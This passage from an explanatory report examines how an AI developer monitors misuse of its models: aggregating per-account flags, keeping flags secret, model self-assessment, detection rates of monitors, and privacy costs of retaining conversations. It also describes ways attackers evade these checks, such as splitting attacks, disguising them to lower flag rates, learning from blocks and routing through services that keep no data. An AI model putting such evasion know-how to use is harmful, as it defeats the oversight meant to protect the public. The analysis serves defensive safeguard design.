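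Anthropic reduces that work by grouping flags by account every night and sending accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. If a harmless user has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistaken flag, the chance of three or more flags is only about 0.1%. An attacker who also has 20 conversations, and disguises the attack well enough to cut the chance of a flag to 20% in each, would still get three or more flags 79% of the time. Monitoring can therefore catch an attack split into pieces, which a classifier that judges each piece separately may miss.

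In practice, mistaken flags cluster by user. A security professional or a crime novelist may set off the same false alarm every day, so grouping flags by account works worst for some of the people whom a wide margin already blocks most. They can keep working, but a stranger may read their conversations, and a careless reviewer could ban them.

Secrecy also makes flags more useful. When Anthropic's researchers tested using self-assessment to block attacks immediately, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to AI寒武纪. Attackers could learn from each block, as they can from Fable 5's fallback notices, but not from a silent flag.

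O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that fools a model into answering may also fool it when it assesses the answer. Separate classifiers don't have this weakness, which would be a strong reason not to replace them with self-assessment, but Anthropic uses self-assessment as an extra layer.

### When a flag comes too late

Some attacks finish before anyone reviews the flags. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another intrusion took only hours from first access to bulk theft. A nightly review would have found both attacks after the damage was done. It would have had a much better chance of catching the Changsha group or the hacktivist in time, because they worked for weeks or months.

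Monitoring can therefore replace some blocking where an attacker needs many answers over a long time, but not where a single answer could do great harm. The poxvirus application took about an hour, but the planned laboratory work would take much longer, so Anthropic could still warn the authorities. A working attack on widely used software leaves less time to respond.

Monitors that flag harmful conversations earlier tend to miss more of them. In a test reported in *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a monitor called CRC caught 32% of harmful conversations, on average about 26% of the way through. Another, called e-valuator, caught 54%, on average about 55% of the way through. If harm accumulated evenly through each conversation, stopping conversations when they were flagged would prevent about 24% of the total harm with either monitor. CRC would be better where the harmful part comes early,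 and e-valuator where the developer mainly wants to identify the user.

### What retention costs in privacy

Monitoring across many conversations requires storing them. Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule to Mythos-class models even when customers use them through another company's cloud. It says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, logs every time an employee looks at it, and does not train models on it. It also uses the data to find mistaken blocks, so keeping conversations may help it narrow the safety margin.

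The loss of privacy is still considerable. Conversations can contain trade secrets, medical details and passwords, and stored copies can be stolen. Anthropic's September report shows how much an investigator can learn about a user. It states that one of the Changsha students had interned at a particular security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. An innocent user's conversations may reveal just as much. Self-assessment adds another record, in which an AI labels the user's request as potentially harmful and gives a reason.

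But exemptions from data retention also attract people who want to hide what they are doing. The covert platform for life scientists used a service that kept no data, and after the bans its customers continued to reach Claude through partners with similar arrangements. Anthropic concluded that it could offer its best biology abilities safely only if it kept some data and verified its users' identities.

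In November Anthropic opened a public test of a possible compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This should work well for an honest company with a dishonest employee or a stolen key. It protects less well when the customer is hiding the misuse, as the covert platform was, unless Anthropic can ensure that the customer does not tamper with the records.
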